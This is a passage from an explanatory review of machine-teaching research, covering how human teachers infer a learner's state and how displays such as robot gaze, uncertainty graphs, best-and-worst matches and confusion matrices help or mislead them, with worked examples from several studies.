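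The teacher can fix this by asking once for the learner's estimate, after the first example. If the learner answers $1,100, she can show it a rent of $800. The estimate now counts as two examples, so the new average is $1,000. In Melo and colleagues' simulation, a teacher who asked needed only 4 examples to reach the accuracy that a teacher who didn't ask reached after 20, even though the learner's answers were noisy.

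They then had a program teach 62 engineering students the average rent in an unnamed American city. The students guessed again after every example. For the first group, the program computed each example from the student's latest guess. For the second, it used only the first three guesses to build a fixed model of the student. The third group saw random rents. The first group's errors were significantly lower after both 8 and 30 rounds. The second group did better than the third, but by a smaller margin than it trailed the first. This is good evidence that up-to-date knowledge of a learner is valuable to a teacher that can compute examples from it, but human teachers may not use such knowledge so well.

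*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) concludes that a good estimate of the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the learner, is much more important than a good estimate of what the learner knew at the start. A teacher who is shown the learner's predictions before and after an example can estimate both.

### Working out the state of an unknown learner

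If a teacher doesn't know the learner's state in advance, she can try to work it out from the learner's answers. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a teacher who cannot see inside the learner and describes examples in different terms than the learner does, much as a person and a robot would. She does know what type of model the learner uses and how it updates. At intervals she tests the learner by asking for its predictions on a few items. From the answers she builds a "virtual learner", a copy in her own terms that would give the same predictions, then picks the example that would bring this copy closest to the target.

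In principle, a learner reveals far more about its state when it returns its confidence than when it returns only its answer. Suppose the teacher describes each item by d features. If the learner answers with a number, such as a probability, d suitable questions are enough to make the teacher's copy exact, because each answer supplies one equation in the d unknown weights. If the learner answers only yes or no, the number of questions grows roughly with d², and the copy is still only approximate. The teacher must also know the overall size of the learner's weights beforehand, because doubling every weight would not change any of the answers.

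Liu and colleagues tested the method on a learner that had to tell handwritten 7s from 9s and returned only yes-or-no answers. At first, the teacher that relied on exams did about as well as one that could see everything, but later it did worse because of errors in its copy of the learner. These comparisons don't count the exam questions, so they measure how well the teacher chose examples, not the total effort.

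Sometimes one exam at the start is enough, because the teacher can then calculate every later update to the learner's state. But if the learner forgets or someone else also teaches it, she has to keep examining it.

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the teacher doesn't even know what kinds of rule the learner can consider. For example, a learner might classify items by one of three measurements, and the teacher doesn't know which. The "yes" items have the measurements (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the "no" items are the same with minus signs. A learner that uses the first measurement needs only two examples, (1, 2, 3) and its negative. Without (1, 2, 3), it could put its cut-off at 1.5 and get that item wrong. Likewise, a learner that uses the second measurement needs (2, 1, 3) and its negative, and one that uses the third needs (2,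 3, 1) and its negative. A teacher who can't find out which measurement the learner uses has to show all six items. With 1,000 measurements in the same pattern, she would have to show 2,000 items to a learner that needed only two.

Checking for the learner's mistakes restores most of the advantage. In Dasgupta and colleagues' method, the teacher gives a few examples, looks for mistakes in the resulting classifier, and draws further examples mainly from the items the learner keeps getting wrong. If the smallest possible lesson has t examples, the method needs at most about t · log|X| · log|H| examples, where |X| is the number of items and |H| is the number of rules the learner might consider. In one test with 4,000 data points, 19 examples in five batches had the same effect as training on all 4,000. In another version, the teacher goes through the items in random order, and the learner answers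 "yes", "no" or "?", where "?" means that the rules it is still considering disagree. The teacher labels only the items marked "?".

But checking the learner's state can take many tests. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in the worst case the teacher must either check or teach every item, and the lesson with 19 examples required checking thousands of points after each batch. An automatic teacher can do a lot of testing. In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), for example, a stronger language model sets diagnostic tests for a weaker one before writing lessons for it. A person cannot read thousands of answers, but people do something similar more casually when they notice how the learner handles each example and choose the next one accordingly. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes this as a process where both user and machine learn. An interface could help by showing the learner's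 state during the lesson, so the teacher doesn't have to stop to test it.

### A robot that predicts its teacher's next action

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, designed a learner signal of this type, which their title calls feedback. The teacher shows a robot how to sort objects into bins. When she picks up an object, the robot indicates where it expects her to put it, and then she puts it in the correct bin. If the robot indicates the wrong bin, she learns something about its state without asking.

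The robot learns by inverse reinforcement learning, so it tries to infer the goal behind her actions. It describes each possible placement by features, such as the distance to the bin and whether the shapes match. A candidate goal θ is a set of weights on these features, and the robot's belief b(θ) is the probability it gives to each candidate. It assumes that the teacher tends to choose good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

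p(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in situation s if θ is the goal, and a higher β models a teacher who makes fewer mistakes. After each demonstration, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate goal by the probability of the teacher's action under that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

To predict her next action, the robot averages over its belief:

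P(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

The learner indicates the action with the highest probability. In the sorting task, where an action always has the same result, it moves at its top speed multiplied by that probability, so slow movement means low confidence.

For a simplified case, suppose the robot is working out which of two rules the teacher uses to sort objects into three bins. It gives a probability of 0.8 to "everything goes in the nearest bin" and 0.2 to her real rule, under which objects from an inner ring go in the nearest bin and objects from an outer ring go in the bin with the same shape. Under either rule, it expects her to choose the bin that rule specifies 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

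The teacher picks up an outer-ring object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3. The probability of bin 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, and that of bin 3 is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. The robot therefore turns to bin 1 at 73% of its top speed, and the teacher can see that it has the wrong rule. When she puts the object in bin 3, the robot's belief in the real rule rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82, so it will predict the next object of this kind correctly.

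If she had picked up an inner-ring object instead, both rules would have predicted the nearest bin. The robot would have turned to the correct bin at 90% of its top speed, and the demonstration would not have changed its belief. A teacher who chose only inner-ring objects would see a confident robot that was always right, even though it would fail on most of the outer ring. The signal reveals the mistake only when the teacher tries an object on which the two rules disagree.

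### Two models of a teacher who tracks the learner

Before testing people, Huang and colleagues worked out what an ideal teacher could gain from the signal. They modelled two such teachers, who know how the robot updates its belief but don't know its initial belief or which features it takes into account.

The "uncertainty-aware" teacher keeps a list of possible learners, each with its own starting belief and features. When the robot makes a prediction, she calculates how likely each possible learner was to make that prediction at that speed, and raises the probability of those that fit. She then works out how her demonstration will change each learner. Her next example is the one that should produce the best average performance across the learners on her list.

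The "iterative" teacher is simpler. She ignores the possibility that the robot started with a bias or lacks a feature, and keeps a single estimate of which goals it currently favours. She revises this estimate when the robot's prediction or speed surprises her, and after each demonstration. Huang and colleagues had her ignore unsurprising signals because, if she already had a perfect model of the robot, revising it after every signal would make it worse.

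In the simulations, teachers taught robots to sort 50 objects into 3 bins using 3 features. Some robots began with a strong bias towards the wrong goal. Others either ignored one feature or learned separate weights for each bin, and neither type could ever learn the task. The signal improved learning only for the robots that began with a bias. For all three types, however, the uncertainty-aware teacher soon identified the type of learner and could estimate its performance almost perfectly. Without signals, the teachers substantially overestimated the robots' performance.

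A good estimate of the learner is useful even when the robot cannot learn the task, because the teacher then knows to stop. But the uncertainty-aware teacher has a big advantage over real people, since her list of possible learners always includes the true one. Someone who has never considered that a robot might be unable to perceive shape could watch it make the same mistake many times without working out why.

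### Measuring what the teacher gets wrong

Huang and colleagues calculated the mental model discrepancy, which is the teacher's estimate of the learner's ability minus the learner's measured ability. The estimate is the teacher's rating of how well the learner has learned a rule, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The measured ability is the probability that the learner assigns to the correct bin, averaged over all the objects the rule covers.

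We can calculate the discrepancy by hand for the robot in the example above. Before the teacher's first outer-ring demonstration, the robot gives the correct bin a probability of 0.22 for the kind of object she picked up. Suppose all outer-ring objects are of this kind, so that 0.22 is its measured ability on the outer-ring rule. The teacher has seen it sort only inner-ring objects, and suppose she rates it 6 on a seven-point scale for the outer-ring rule. Her rating rescales to (6 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.83, and the discrepancy is 0.83 − 0.22 = +0.61, a large overestimate. After the demonstration, the robot's measured ability is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.75. If the robot's mistake has shaken her confidence and she now rates it only 3, her rating rescales to 0.33 and the discrepancy is about −0.41, an underestimate.

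Small values mean little, because a teacher who gives a rating of 6 out of 7 isn't literally stating a probability. In this example, even a robot that was certain of the real rule would score only 0.9, so a teacher who correctly gave it full marks would appear to overestimate it by 0.1. The measure works better for comparing conditions than for judging a single teacher.

### Eighty-seven people and a virtual learner

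For the online study, Huang and colleagues recruited 87 people to teach a virtual learner the same two rules, nearest bin for the inner ring and same shape for the outer ring. They asked people to use as few examples as possible while making sure the learner got the rules right. When the signal was on, the learner's avatar moved to the bin it predicted and announced its guess. The object then went to the correct bin, and the learner acknowledged any mistake.

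The learners started in different states. Some had a uniform prior, which gave every candidate goal the same probability. Others had a biased prior that strongly favoured the nearest bin. A third group couldn't take shape into account, so it couldn't learn the outer-ring rule. Each person taught one type of learner, first without signals and then with them.

| Type of learner | Final performance with signals | Teacher's judgement of the learner | Choice of examples |
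|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | No difference | More accurate for both rules | No clear change |
| Biased prior | Better | No significant change | More from the outer ring |
| Unable to use shape | Worse | More accurate for the outer-ring rule | More from the outer ring, and more examples in total |

Signals most clearly improved teaching when the learner had a biased prior. Its avatar kept going to the nearest bin for outer-ring objects, so people gave it more outer-ring examples, which were what it needed. The learner with a uniform prior did equally well with or without signals, but without them its teachers couldn't tell how well it had done. With signals, teachers were rightly more confident that it had learned both rules.

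Signals lowered the performance of the learner that couldn't use shape. People could see it was failing on the outer ring, so they kept trying to teach it a rule it couldn't learn. The extra examples probably distorted what it had learned about the inner ring, although Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. By the end, its teachers did at least realise that it hadn't learned the outer-ring rule, and they were less willing to teach it again.

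People's judgement of a learner and the learner's own learning therefore don't always improve together. Signals improved learning for the biased learner but didn't significantly change how accurately people judged it at the end. For the other two learners, signals improved people's judgement but not the learning. Designers could disagree about whether the display works, depending on whether they want a better-trained learner or a better-informed owner.

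Practice could account for some of the changes, because everyone taught with signals second. But practice alone seems unlikely to have helped one learner, harmed another and made no difference to the third. The analysis of learner performance also seems to treat repeated measurements from one session as independent, since it has 1,925 degrees of freedom, far more than 87 people could supply if each counted once or twice. This would make the results look more certain than they are.

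Huang and colleagues also tested a learner that always moved at the same speed, so it showed its best guess but not its confidence. People taught this learner just as well. They tended to overestimate how well it had learned the outer-ring rule, perhaps because they read the steady speed as steady confidence. But they found it easier to decide when to stop, and were happier to teach it again. Liu and colleagues' mathematics suggests that a numerical answer should be far more useful to a teacher than a yes or no, but the people in Huang and colleagues' study got little from the extra information, at least when speed conveyed it.

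### Seventeen people and a PR2 robot

In the online study, the learner announced its guesses. Huang and colleagues then replaced these announcements with gaze on a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, which turned its head towards the bin it expected the teacher to use. Other researchers have used gaze to show what a robot itself is about to do. Seventeen students taught the PR2 the same sorting task, first without gaze and then with it. The robot always had the biased prior, the condition in which signals had helped most. To find out whether people would understand the gaze naturally, Huang and colleagues didn't explain it.

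Nine people realised that the robot's gaze had to do with its idea of the sorting rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the lesson. When the robot looked at the bin directly in front of it, the movement resembled a nod.

Only the nine teachers who understood the gaze taught better with it. They gave more examples from the outer ring, the robot learned more, and they judged more accurately how well it had learned the inner-ring rule. The other eight showed none of these improvements, yet they still said that gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. The signal made them confident without helping them understand, which is arguably worse than no signal. Hardly anybody in either group noticed that the head moved at different speeds.

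Huang and colleagues treat these results as trends because there were so few participants. The nine who worked out what the gaze meant may also have been more attentive teachers, who gained more from a second attempt for that reason. To settle this, researchers would need to explain the gaze to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

### Conditions for transparency to help

Transparency can help only if the teacher is wrong or unsure about the learner's state. In practice, even an accurate picture of that state goes out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni give the example of a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the cutlery goes, another corrects the position of the mug later in the week, and then the first returns and needlessly teaches the mug's position again.

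In one simulation, four teachers took turns, and none saw what the others taught. When the goal had 20 features, teachers with perfect knowledge of the learner needed about 16 rounds to reach a set standard, and teachers with outdated knowledge needed about 22. Even outdated knowledge was much better than letting the learner choose its own questions, which took about 32 rounds. A short statement from the learner at the start of each turn cut the 22 rounds to about 19 if the learner chose it to correct what that particular teacher had missed. A statement summarising the learner's average belief didn't help with 20 or more features.

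With people, the benefit was smaller. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a virtual robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, alternating with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Tailored statements brought the robot closer to the right goal than no statements did, by 0.30 standard deviations of the within-person difference, and closer than summaries did, by 0.24. These differences include the simulated teacher's contribution. In the participants' own turns, tailored statements were still better than none, but not significantly better than summaries.

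The learner must also be able to learn the task, because better examples cannot give it a feature that it lacks. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) point out in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* that a teacher whose target is out of the learner's reach can only aim for the best available approximation. The display's purpose is then to get the teacher to stop, settle for less or ask somebody to change the learner. Huang and colleagues' avatar did this slowly. It showed that the learner was getting outer-ring objects wrong, but not that it couldn't use shape, so people used extra examples to find this out.

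Finally, the teacher has to be able to use the information to teach better. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a learner that tries to detect when its teacher is wrong about what it knows. People taught it a rule for sorting cards. If a teacher kept showing cards that differed in shape, for instance, the learner could reply that she seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that the rule might still be about fill. Among 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards after these replies than after two ordinary statements about the learner's confidence, and they rated the replies as more useful. But they were no more confident, spent just as long teaching, and gave about as many unnecessary cards after the learner had the rule.

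Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, show how difficult it can be to act on such information. They asked people to teach a robot called Simon that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. Each piece had a colour, a shape and a size, and three of these six features mattered. The best possible lesson has five examples: a house, another house with every irrelevant feature changed, and three arrangements that each fail to be a house in only one respect. The number of rules Simon could still be considering falls from 64 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

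People teaching the robot Simon could test it at any time by asking whether an arrangement was a house. Even so, only 6 of the 24 who taught the physical robot gave it enough examples to single out the rule, and they needed about 11 on average. In a second experiment, with a simulated Simon, ten people received the best strategy in writing before teaching a new concept, but only one singled out the rule in five examples. Most had no trouble with the positive examples. They understood that they should change one property at a time for the negative examples, but they often changed the same property again. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the teacher provide the positive examples and the robot ask about the rest.

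## Choosing what the learner shows

A designer can show the teacher the learner's recent scores, its uncertainty, its current predictions or the reasons for them, a selection of examples, or a history of its earlier versions, or can let the teacher try the learner out. Teachers have several decisions to make, such as what to teach next, how to answer a question and when to stop, and a display that helps with one decision can hinder another.

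### Two graphs above a Tetris board

Li, Hung and colleagues compared two of these options in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013). They recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 from more than ten countries and randomly assigned them to three versions of a web page for training a TAMER agent to play Tetris. Participants pressed keys to approve or disapprove of the agent's moves, and could return as often as they liked for seven days. The researchers excluded 19 people who never started or who accidentally trained several agents, which left 51.

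Sixteen of these people saw only the Tetris board. Another 16 also saw a performance graph above the board, with one bar per game showing the number of lines the agent had cleared. The other 19 saw an uncertainty graph, which looked much the same but had one bar per piece. The agent used the same learning algorithm in all three versions and did not use the numbers in the graphs, so a graph could affect the agent only by changing what people did.

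Li and colleagues based the agent's uncertainty on how far the current board was from boards that had already received feedback. The agent describes a board by 46 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. For the current board s, the program finds the three most similar boards on which the teacher has given feedback and calculates

U(s) = 0.55·d₁ + 0.30·d₂ + 0.15·d₃

where d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, d₂ the distance to the next and d₃ the distance to the third. Suppose these distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is then 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the teacher now presses a key, the current board joins the list at a distance of zero. The three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty drops to 6. Either key has this effect, so a teacher can shorten the bar just as well by praising a terrible move.

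Li and colleagues chose this measure because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible, and they reasoned that feedback on many kinds of board would also improve the agent. But it measures how well the feedback has covered boards like the current one, so it can miss uncertainty about what to do. On a familiar board, the bar would be short even if the agent predicted nearly the same reward for two placements.

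Both graphs made people work harder:

| | No graph | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | Baseline | 220% more | 128% more |
| Pieces placed during training | Baseline | 565% more | 274% more |
| Key presses | Baseline | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines the trained agent cleared per game | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The exact sizes of the increases are uncertain because the journal version, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), has "2.2 times more" where the earlier paper had "220% more". The performance group may therefore have trained for either 2.2 or 3.2 times as long as the control group. On either reading, the performance graph kept people training for longer, while the uncertainty graph got them to press more keys. Dividing key presses by pieces shows that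 people with the performance graph responded less than half as often per piece as people with no graph, and people with the uncertainty graph responded 30 to 40% more often than those with no graph.

In the 20 games that each agent played after training, the performance-graph group scored higher than the control group and the uncertainty-graph group scored lower, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). Li and colleagues nevertheless report in the abstracts of both papers that only the performance graph improved the agents. The p-value for the performance group's 315-line lead implies a standard error of about 500 lines, so the true effect could be a large gain or a large loss. Li and colleagues point out that the performance group was consistently ahead and the uncertainty group consistently behind during training, but this adds little evidence because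 the same few agents supply every point on each curve. The safest conclusion is that the uncertainty graph drew several times as much feedback with no sign of a better agent.

### Teaching the agent or shrinking the bar

Li and colleagues explain the scores with a management maxim, "you get what you measure". In their view, people who saw the agent's performance tried to raise it, and people who saw its uncertainty tried to lower it, even when they had no real opinion about the agent's move.

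Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in the kinds of board that received feedback. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of features along which the boards vary most. One combination was roughly the height of the stack, and another was whether the stack was higher in the middle or at the sides. After about the first 300 pieces, people with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider range of shapes than the others did, including many stacks that were high in the middle. The researchers suspected that feedback on these stacks did little to help the agents learn. Within the uncertainty group, people who kept to a narrower range trained better agents.

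They also simulated a distracted teacher. In the control group's records, they gave each move that had received no feedback a random approval or disapproval with probability ε, as if the teacher had pressed any key to shorten the bar. They then trained new agents on the altered records, repeating this ten times for each person and each value of ε. The more random feedback they added, the lower both the uncertainty and the score. With ε at 0.25, both were close to those of the real uncertainty group.

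The match is poorer over the whole course of training. An ε of 0.25 fits the first 400 pieces, but after that the real group's uncertainty was lower than the simulation predicts and closer to what an ε of 0.5 would give. Li and colleagues conclude that people became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving. The simulation makes it plausible that careless key presses could do this much damage, but it can't show that people pressed keys carelessly. A more direct check would compare their feedback with a strong Tetris program's evaluations, to see whether the uncertainty group's feedback disagreed with them more often.

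The standard errors are large enough that chance could explain the scores. Divided attention could also explain them. The uncertainty graph changed with every piece, whereas the performance graph changed only when the agent cleared a line, so people with the uncertainty graph had less time to look at the board. But they could slow the pieces down, which makes this explanation less likely. Cause and effect could also run partly the other way, since an agent that plays badly gives its teacher more to correct.

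If people treated the bar as a score to beat, the most competitive people should have done so most. But competitiveness, as measured by a questionnaire, predicted neither how much feedback people gave nor how well their agents played. In the uncertainty group, more empathetic people tended to train worse agents (a correlation of −0.73), perhaps because they were trying to reassure an agent that looked unsure. However, only 38 people filled in the questionnaire, and Li and colleagues calculated 24 correlations, so a strong one could easily arise by chance.

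Testing one more graph would help distinguish between these explanations. The graph would change with every piece, like the uncertainty graph, but key presses would not directly affect it. If people who saw this graph also pressed more keys and trained worse agents, the maxim would be the wrong explanation.

### A score that people can raise without teaching anything

Li and colleagues believed they were the first to find evidence that the maxim applies to training agents. A similar case had already appeared in CueFlik, a tool for sorting web images by their appearance (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008). Someone who searches for "stereo" and wants only product photos drags in a few images that fit and a few that don't. CueFlik then ranks the remaining results by how closely they resemble each kind of example.

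A later version included a graph of the classifier's estimated reliability, which changed after every action. The program calculated the estimate by leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets aside each example in turn, trains on the others, and checks whether the result classifies the missing example correctly. *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) reports that people treated this estimate as "a quantity to maximize". One participant admitted to wanting the graph to go up instead of concentrating on the images. People with the graph, which was part of a larger display of past models, spent more time and did more, but their classifiers were no better.

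The CueFlik finding is better evidence for the maxim than the Tetris scores, because people described this behavior themselves. It also rules out the lesson that Tetris suggests, to show performance and hide uncertainty, because CueFlik's graph showed performance and people still wasted effort on it.

It matters more whether a teacher can improve the number without improving the learner. In Tetris, the agent clears more lines only by playing better or getting lucky with the pieces, but the uncertainty bar shrinks whichever key the teacher presses. CueFlik's reliability estimate is more like the uncertainty bar than the line count, because the program tests the classifier on the teacher's own examples. If she adds a near-copy of an image she has already labelled, each image makes the other easy to classify, so the estimate can rise even though the classifier has learned almost nothing.

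Numbers on a screen can motivate people. In their review of the field, Amershi and colleagues describe a study of the film recommendation site MovieLens in which people rated more films when they could see how much their ratings would help other users, and more still if those users had similar tastes. Showing such numbers is enough for a designer who only needs more input.

### Trying the learner out

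Teachers can also ignore the score and judge the learner by using it. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied musicians who could do either. Their program, the Wekinator, lets a musician make a gesture in front of a camera or sensor, pair it with a sound or a label, train a model in a few seconds and then play it. She can judge the model by its cross-validation score or by making new gestures and observing the result.

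Seven composers used the Wekinator over ten weeks and never ran cross-validation. A class of 21 students ran it about once per task, but tried their models nearly five times. A professional cellist building classifiers for the movements of a bow fitted with sensors ran cross-validation 1.8 times per task and tried her models 5.4 times. Her figures are weaker evidence because Fiebrink and colleagues asked her to try each new version and rate it from 1 to 10.

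Fiebrink and colleagues later used those ratings to check the scores, by calculating the cross-validation accuracy of every version and comparing it with the cellist's rating. The versions she preferred had higher accuracy for two of the six classifiers (correlations of 0.93 and 0.65), but tended to have lower accuracy for the other four (correlations between −0.44 and −0.74). Some of these correlations may rest on as few as three versions, so their exact sizes mean little.

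The disagreement came from faults in the training examples. In one early set, the cellist had mislabelled every example of one bow position. A classifier can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct answer, so it scored well but was useless. In other sets, she had probably changed strings whenever she changed the type of bow stroke, and the classifier had learned to recognise the string instead of the stroke. Cross-validation could not detect either fault because it treats the teacher's labels as correct, but she noticed once she started playing. After fixing the examples, she eventually rated all four classifiers 10.

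Trying a model out also let people judge things that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The cellist minded if the output flickered between two labels as she moved the bow, but cared less about exactly where it changed. A mistake that a human cellist might make bothered her less than an absurd one. The composers, who were inventing new instruments, liked a model that surprised them.

People also learned to teach better. Students found that they should exaggerate their gestures, tilting the sensor all the way instead of halfway. Twelve of them changed which gestures they wanted to use, either because the model couldn't learn the original ones or because it did something unexpectedly good with another. Changing the target is sensible when the learner can't reach it, but the teachers of Huang and colleagues' virtual robot couldn't do so because they had a fixed rule to teach. The cellist discovered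 that her spiccato and ricochet bow strokes were too similar, and improved her spiccato.

She also made good use of an uncertainty display that she built with the researchers' help. It showed the probability the classifier gave each label. When the classifier chose the right label but gave high probabilities to several wrong ones, she usually added more examples. For three types of stroke, the classifier often chose the wrong label, but she noticed that its probabilities formed a recognisable pattern, which a few lines of code could turn into the right answer. Unlike the Tetris players, she chose each test herself and knew the correct label before she looked at the display, so she could tell whether the classifier was right but unsure or confidently wrong. She was one expert with a lot of help, so her experience shows only that an uncertainty display can be useful.

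Nobody in these studies used a version of the Wekinator that couldn't be played, so the studies don't measure how much trying a model out improves it. A teacher who tries a model out also finds only the faults that her own tests expose. Trying a model out is slow, too, whereas each of the cellist's cross-validation runs took about a second. The cellist used cross-validation mainly to compare algorithms trained on the same examples.

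### Which examples to put in front of the teacher

Nobody can try a classifier on thousands of images one at a time, so the designer has to choose which results the teacher sees. CueFlik gives each image a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance to the nearest example that fits and d₋ the distance to the nearest one that doesn't. An image at distance 1 from the first and 3 from the second scores 0.75. Images equally far from both score 0.5, and CueFlik is least sure about these.

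Fogarty and colleagues had 12 people teach an image classifier concepts such as "product photo" and "quiet scenery". Some versions showed people all of the roughly 1,000 images in order of their scores, while others showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. The researchers hid ten target images and measured how far each person's classifier moved them up the ranking. People trained better classifiers, in less time and with fewer examples, when they saw only the best and worst matches.

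Fogarty and colleagues think the full ranking drew people's attention to the uncertain middle, where they could always find another small mistake to fix. The images there are often unusual, and a classifier that learns from many of them may pick up irrelevant details. People who saw only the two ends could stop once both looked right. Some versions also added about ten images that CueFlik classified with low confidence. In theory these are the most informative images to label, but adding them made no significant difference to classifier quality.

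The best and worst matches closely resemble images that the teacher has already labelled, so labelling them teaches the classifier little. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) replaced these matches with an overview of the images that CueFlik currently accepted and another of those it rejected. The program builds each overview one image at a time, choosing images that differ from those it has already picked but are typical of those it hasn't.

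Twenty people tried four kinds of overview and the best-and-worst display, with the same number of images on screen each time. The table gives the average rank of the hidden targets, where a lower number is better:

| | Overviews | Best and worst matches |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at the person's best moment | 128 | 149 |
| Time to reach that moment | 108 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Further time spent teaching | 89 seconds | 56 seconds |
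| Rank at the end | 178 | 223 |

Overviews led to better classifiers, both at their best and at the end. The time people took to reach their best classifier did not differ significantly. A simpler overview that left out the clusters of similar images around each choice did better than one that included them, perhaps because the clusters left less room for variety.

But with every display, people kept teaching after their classifier had reached its best, and made it worse. One complained that "as I kept going it did worse". The loss was at least as large as the difference between the displays. If people who used the best and worst matches had stopped at their best moment, they would have beaten those who used overviews and carried on, by 149 to 178. But they couldn't tell when to stop, because the hidden targets were the only reliable measure of quality. Amershi and colleagues suggest that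 overviews may even make this harder, because the variety that makes them informative includes borderline images that make the classifier look worse than it is.

If people can't tell when to stop, a designer can at least make it easy to go back. A follow-up study, *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010), let people undo actions, remove examples and return to earlier versions of the classifier. People did so in 68% of tasks and trained better classifiers in the same amount of time, though according to the abstract, the improvement was for difficult concepts. One person compared working without these tools to typing "without a backspace key". Some classifiers still got worse towards the end.

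The same study introduced the reliability graph that people tried to raise, and showed it in a history of past models next to pictures of each model's top results. Being able to return to past models improved the classifiers, but seeing the history didn't.

A confusion matrix counts the learner's mistakes instead of showing the teacher individual examples. It is a table with a cell for each combination of correct and predicted category, so the teacher can see, for example, whether an email filter more often lets spam through or throws away real mail. Amershi and colleagues describe ManiMatrix, a tool that lets people click on a cell to ask for fewer mistakes of that kind. The program adjusts the classifier and colours the cells that have changed, so people can see whether other mistakes have become more common. Machine-learning novices were quickly able to adjust classifiers as they wanted.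 The counts still depend on somebody having labelled the test examples correctly, so a confusion matrix would not have helped the cellist.

### Showing a prediction before the teacher answers

When the learner asks for a label, the designer has to decide what to show with the question. In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) identified the five most popular features that earlier systems had shown people: the learner's uncertainty, the amount of context, how detailed or abstract that context was, the learner's predicted answer, and a request for the user's feedback. In their first study, people labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the second, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged from descriptions of strangers' work how easily someone could interrupt them. Rosenthal and Dey checked these judgements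 against the strangers' own reports.

According to Amershi and colleagues' summary, people in both studies labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the learner's prediction, but not its uncertainty. The maxim about measurement doesn't easily explain this, because someone answering a single question has no bar to push down. People may have trusted correct predictions less when they saw that the learner was unsure, or the extra number may just have distracted them.

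Showing predictions, which the result seems to support, could also pull the teacher towards the learner's mistakes, even if her overall accuracy rises. Suppose the learner predicts 80 out of 100 labels correctly, and a teacher who can't see the predictions gets 85% right, whether or not the learner does. When she can see them, her accuracy rises to 95% where the learner is right and falls to 65% where it is wrong. She now gets 76 + 13 = 89 labels right instead of 85. But on the 20 items the learner got wrong, where it needs her help, she gets only 13 right instead of 17.

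These numbers are invented, and it is unclear from the summaries of Rosenthal and Dey's studies whether anything like this happened. A designer can find out by measuring the teacher's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The risk is greatest when the learner chooses which questions to ask, since it will tend to choose items it predicts poorly. Huang and colleagues' experiment with predicted next actions can't show whether this happens, because in their online study each object went to the correct bin whatever the learner had guessed.

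One precaution is to ask for the teacher's answer first and show the learner's prediction only if the two disagree. She can then catch a slip without having started from the prediction. The same precaution would make sense for people who compare a language model's answers. If the interface marked the answer that the reward model predicted would win, people might agree with it more often, and their comparisons would be less useful for correcting the reward model.

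### Matching the display to the decision

No display in these studies supported every decision equally well. An interface that supports several decisions may have to switch displays, for example showing overviews while the teacher chooses examples and the best and worst matches when she decides whether to stop.

| What the teacher sees | Decision it supports | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|
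| Recent performance | Whether the teaching is working and worth continuing | People chase the score, which does harm if they can raise it without improving the learner |
| Uncertainty | Where to give the next lesson | More feedback with no sign of a better agent in Tetris, and less accurate labels in Rosenthal and Dey's studies |
| Current prediction | Whether an item needs a lesson, and which label to give | It may pull the teacher towards the learner's mistakes |
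| Best and worst matches | Whether the learner has roughly the right idea, and when to stop | Labelling them teaches the learner little |
| Overview of varied examples | Which example to teach next | It may make quality harder to judge, and people teach for too long |
| Confusion matrix | Which kind of mistake to reduce | It is wrong wherever the labels are wrong |
| History of past models, with undo | Whether to go back | The history alone cost people time without improving their classifiers |
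| A chance to try the learner out | Whether it does the job, and what is wrong with the examples | It misses any fault that the teacher doesn't think to test |

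## Choosing how the learner shows it

A robot that is unsure of its next move can show a percentage on a screen, hesitate, glance at its teacher, say that it is unsure, or inflate a sleeve under her hand. All of these express the same uncertainty, but the teacher has to attend to each one differently and may take it to mean something else. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) distinguishes implicit communication, in which the teacher works out what the robot knows by watching it act, from explicit signals that a designer adds to communicate it. Gaze and hesitation fall in between, because a designer adds them but often leaves the teacher to guess what they mean.

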